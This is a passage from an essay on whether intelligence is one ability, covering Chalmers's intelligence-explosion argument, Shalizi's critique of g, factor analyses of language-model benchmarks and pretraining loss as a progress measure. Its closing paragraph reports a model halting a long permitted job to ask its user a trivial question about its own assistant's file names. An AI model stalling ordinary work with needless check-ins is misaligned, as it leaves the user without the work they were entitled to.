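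Neither argument requires intelligence to come from a single mechanism. Alexander himself suspected in 2024 that AI research had "deconstructed intelligence into unintelligent parts" (quoted in Rad Geek People's Daily). More computing power could improve those parts too.

Critics of Alexander's 2023 post answered that human abilities are correlated partly because human brains are built similarly. Nearly everyone has working sight, a long-term memory and a grasp of language, whereas an AI system can lack any of them. A language model may explain the rules of football perfectly but be unable to kick a ball, and asking whether it is smarter than a self-driving car is not very useful.

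This is a good reason not to expect all AI systems to fall on one scale, but a weaker objection to the claim about resources. *the local unit of intelligence is flops*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes that claim only for systems that share an architecture. A commenter there correctly objected that no amount of computing power will make a hash map (a kind of lookup table) intelligent, but Chalmers needs only one type of system in which the important abilities rise together.

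How fast abilities improve is a harder question. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and disputes the growth assumptions instead. He cites research showing that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. This is good evidence that added resources can improve very different abilities, though different programs did the work in these cases. It also suggests that each further gain takes far more computing power than the last.

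Even "linearly" depends on the choice of scale, however. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points always corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in rating, but its odds against an opponent who stays the same become ten times better every decade. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some other measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A forecast of exponential growth in "intelligence" therefore means little until the forecaster says which ability will grow and in what units.

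### IQ as a ruler for machines

People who want such a unit sometimes borrow IQ. In *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, another LessWrong discussion, one contributor says that the logarithm of effective computing power "maps well to IQ". A reader might extrapolate from this to an AI with an IQ in the thousands.

An IQ score measures where someone ranks among people. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a person with an IQ of 130 does better than about 98% of the population. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest-ranked of the world's roughly eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, and on the same curve fewer than one person in 10⁷⁸⁰ would score that high. Such a score doesn't correspond to anyone's rank and doesn't measure what a machine can do. The scale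 also has no true zero, so an IQ of 200 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 100.

Those problems would remain even if g were a single mechanism, but Shalizi's argument adds another. An employer can learn something about an applicant's other abilities from a few puzzles because those abilities are correlated in people. If the correlations do not reveal a single underlying ability, there is no reason to assume that a machine with a high score also has the other abilities that usually accompany that score in people.

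Shalizi's simulation provides an illustration, although he did not apply it to machines. Test 5 drew on 473 abilities that no other test used. A machine that was enormously strong in those 473 abilities and average in all others would get an extraordinary score on test 5 and average scores on the other ten tests.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that although language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, this does not establish that they have human-level general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks it. Someone who believes in a causal g should agree, since a machine may lack whatever produces g in human brains.

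### The argument with a bundle of abilities

Chalmers anticipated the objection to a single scale and restated his argument without mentioning intelligence. The new version uses an ability G, which might be programming, and another ability H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. It has two premises:

1. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves. From then on, whenever one system has more G than another, the best system it can create has more G by at least the same proportion.
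2. A large enough increase in G will bring about any given level of H.

Suppose the first such AI has 1.1 times as much G as people do. It can then build a successor with at least 1.1 times its own G, and after n generations G will be at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level. By the 49th generation, G will be more than 100 times that level. H will rise with G, though perhaps more slowly. This reasoning doesn't require a single mechanism behind G and H, or a general factor in human test scores.

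Chalmers's argument does require the gains to stay proportionate. He considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving, G would never rise more than about 21% above the human level.

He expects better because even small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He says the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, cannot show that gains will stay proportionate over many rounds. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. This second point weakens the original argument more than the restated one, which can start directly from design ability.

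The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had replaced intelligence with an "unspecified set of cognitive capacities" and an equally unspecified function connecting them. This is unfair as a criticism of the logic, because Chalmers defines the relation that the function must satisfy, but it is fairer as a criticism of the evidence, because he calls it an open question how far different abilities will rise together.

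The restated version is weaker in one respect. If a single mechanism produced every ability in proportion to its strength, improving that mechanism would improve them all. Separate abilities can improve unevenly. AI research takes programming, but it also takes a sense of which experiments are worth running and which results to trust, and that sense could lag behind.

Thorstad's discussion of bottlenecks shows how much a lagging part can matter. Suppose that nine-tenths of the work on a task becomes s times faster while the last tenth stays the same. The time needed falls from 1 to

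0.1 + 0.9/s

If s is 10, the whole task gets only about 5.3 times faster. If s is 1,000, it gets 9.9 times faster, and no value of s can make it more than ten times faster.

However, research that ran ten times faster would still be an enormous change, and researchers would then have good reason to work on the slow tenth. Doubling the speed of that tenth would raise the limit on the overall speedup from ten times to twenty. Several of Thorstad's other bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build chip factories and generate electricity, are not mental abilities, so they would slow a machine with a single general ability just as much. Chalmers also points out that G need not improve H in the same system. For example, a brilliant programmer with no social skills might build a machine that had them.

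The bundle version is therefore only slightly weaker as reasoning, but it requires more evidence. Its defenders have to show that every ability AI research depends on will either improve or have a substitute. They could not get this evidence from g even if Shalizi had never written his essay.

An uneven system might also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that, on a pluralist view, asking how dangerous a system is to other agents is more useful than asking how intelligent it is. A machine could be superhuman at hacking and persuasion and still misread a cluttered photograph. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that people who expect intelligence to look human may miss signs that a system unlike us is highly capable.

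### Shalizi's own view of AI

Shalizi is skeptical about superintelligent machines, but on different grounds from those in the essay. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, he proposed that the industrial revolution had already been the "singularity", a popular name for the intelligence explosion and the upheaval it would bring. In his account, the vast inhuman systems that came out of the industrial revolution were markets and bureaucracies.

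He took up the comparison again with Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argue that large models are a new way for people to use what others have learned, as writing and print were before them, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. The models also resemble markets and bureaucracies, which reduce more information than anyone could handle to simpler forms that people can act on. A price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know. Shalizi and Farrell were still treating large models as social technologies in May 2026.

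The *Science* article rests on how large models work and on the history of institutions, not on the argument about g. A reader who rejects Shalizi's statistics could still find the comparison with markets convincing, and one who accepts them all could still expect large models to become capable agents. The comparison does not rule out an intelligence explosion. If a technology made from human writing can do AI research, Chalmers's two premises may apply to it whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

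## Do AI systems have a general factor of their own?

AI systems do have a general factor in the statistical sense. Researchers can run Spearman's analysis on them by treating models as the people and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as the tests. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a leading factor appears. It usually accounts for more of the variance than g does in people.

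The first studies disagreed about whether one factor was enough. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The factors were substantially correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the correlation of comprehension with reasoning as 0.51, and with language modelling as 0.43. Correlations like these are consistent with a general factor underlying all three.

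David Ilić and Gignac, the psychologist who had tested mutualism, found one dominant factor. In their first draft, also from 2023, it accounted for 85% of the variance among 1,232 models. In the final version, from 2024, they used 591 models and 12 tests, and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only learned expertise.

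Later studies also find a large leading factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though up to three components were larger than random data would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found a factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance, or 76.8% after the researchers removed the influence of fluid reasoning.

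Shalizi's criticism applies to all of these results, since positive correlations guarantee a leading factor in machines just as they do in people.

### The rise and possible fall of a machine g

Krakauer also considers time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers had published only 42% of the possible scores, so his main analysis uses 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance.

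Much of that is because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, all ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the leading component still accounted for 77% of the variance. So progress over time doesn't fully explain the general factor. But the 77% adds no information to the average correlation, because if five benchmarks all correlate at 0.71, the leading component's share must be (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, which is also 77%.

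He then divided the models into periods and analysed each one separately, this time leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Leading component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that the laboratories all began the same way, with bigger models and more data, and later diverged by adding specialised training, tools and long chains of reasoning.

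The 64% is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the leading component would still explain, on average, between half and two-thirds of the variance. (This calculation is not Krakauer's.) Krakauer says the data are too few to confirm a second dimension.

The earlier drop is better supported, since both periods have a leading component well above chance. It also appears when all five benchmarks are used, with the share falling from 92% to 77%. However, Krakauer does not test whether the two periods differ by more than chance, and with seven models in each they might not. Rising scores could also explain the drop. The average rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and models scoring near the top of a benchmark have little room to differ. A narrow range of scores weakens correlations, as it did among Guilford's university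 students.

Krakauer also thinks the general component hides specialisation. After he subtracted it from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models' gains in one ability come with losses in another, which would support Kelly's claim that every mind has to make trade-offs.

But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it roughly amounts to measuring each score against the model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, the remaining correlations should average about −1/4 even if there are no trade-offs, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found. The correlations that stay positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and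 GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills.

### Models are not a sample of people

Shalizi could simulate 1,000 independent people, but no study of AI has independent subjects. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones and train nearly all of them on overlapping collections of internet text. Many also share a basic design. A hundred such models provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones would, so the usual significance tests overstate the certainty of the results.

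Developers also work to raise scores on all the benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, so some of the positive manifold may reflect what companies choose to improve. Shalizi's similar complaint about test designers turned out to explain little of the positive manifold in humans. Developers' choices could explain more of it in AI systems, because a laboratory can train its models for the tests.

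In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead rate tasks by how much they demand of each of several abilities, and rate models by the demands they can meet. Each model gets a profile rather than a single score, and its ratings don't depend on which other models are in the sample. But the researchers still have to choose the abilities, and a profile cannot show whether one mechanism underlies them.

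### Testing for a common cause

AI developers can test for a common cause by experiment, because they decide how much computing power and which data go into a model. Psychologists have mostly had to argue from correlations, because they cannot randomly assign children larger brains or different childhoods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this on a small scale. They took one published model design and one collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and varied the computing power. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the most computing power they tested, better data had made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times more so. Data and design therefore both affect overall performance, but an overall score can rise even when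 some of the abilities that contribute to it do not improve.

The effect of data also depends on the benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports training experiments in which models scored higher when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to those in the benchmark. Adding medical text should therefore raise scores on medical questions more than on puzzles.

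Even a cause that raised every score would not have to be a single ability. To see why, change Thomson's model so that a bigger training budget improves every ability at once. Suppose there are five benchmarks, each of which adds up 100 abilities, and no ability counts towards more than one benchmark. A model's level in each ability is

b + e

where b depends on the model's budget and is the same for all its abilities, while e is independent from one ability to the next. Let b have a variance of 0.1 across models and e a variance of 1. The budget then accounts for only 9% of the variance in any one ability.

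In a benchmark score, the 100 copies of b add up perfectly, while the 100 different values of e partly cancel. The variance of the score is

100² × 0.1 + 100 × 1 = 1,100

and 1,000 of this comes from the budget. Any two benchmarks therefore correlate at 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, though they have no ability in common. The leading component accounts for about 93% of the variance, slightly more than Krakauer's 90%.

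This general factor has a real cause, and increasing the budget would raise every score. Yet the models have 500 separate abilities, any two of which correlate at only 0.09, and a developer could improve one without changing the others. The common cause is how people make the models, just as nutrition or schooling might explain the correlations among children's abilities. Such a cause may be enough for the intelligence-explosion argument.

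The example may also help explain why the leading factor is larger in machines. Training budgets differ enormously between models, and the more b varies, the stronger the correlations become.

### One number for progress

Pretraining loss is the nearest thing to a direct measure of a common cause inside the models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss. The model is given text it has not seen, and it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

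In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use this number, which he also calls log-perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. This view is much closer to Spearman's idea of a single mechanism than anything in the benchmark studies.

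The post included losses for 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

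Loss predicts overall performance fairly well. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Together, loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variance in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The kind of text used to measure loss, whether code, web pages or something else, made little difference. But at a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving.

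The remaining gains come from outside pretraining. After that stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves this stage out. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the index:

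| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points, and the one with the lowest loss comes third. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

Even the lower bound depends on honest measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z.

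Conversely, loss fell sharply during 2026 without a matching break in two capability indices, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use many output tokens. A model could be better at predicting the next token without being as much better at long, multi-step tasks.

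### What an overall score leaves out

The capability index combines separate abilities, so a good prediction of the index does not show which abilities will improve and may be a poor prediction of any one of them. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* likewise reports that researchers understand well how pretraining performance improves with scale, but have found performance on particular tasks much harder to forecast. When OpenAI published its losses, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

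Abilities can also improve at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, stayed on a linear trend. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models for that kind of task. If so, part of what looks like general progress depends on which tasks developers choose for training.

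OpenAI's current models are a good example of uneven ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median person, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, can manage a team of AI assistants on a long job. But the developer Theo Browne complained that when he asked it to build a new level for a video game, it stopped after two hours to ask him which of two obscure file names one of its own assistants was using (quoted in Willison 2026). This is one user's experience, and the next release may not have the problem, but a person who could run such a project would almost certainly have known not to ask.
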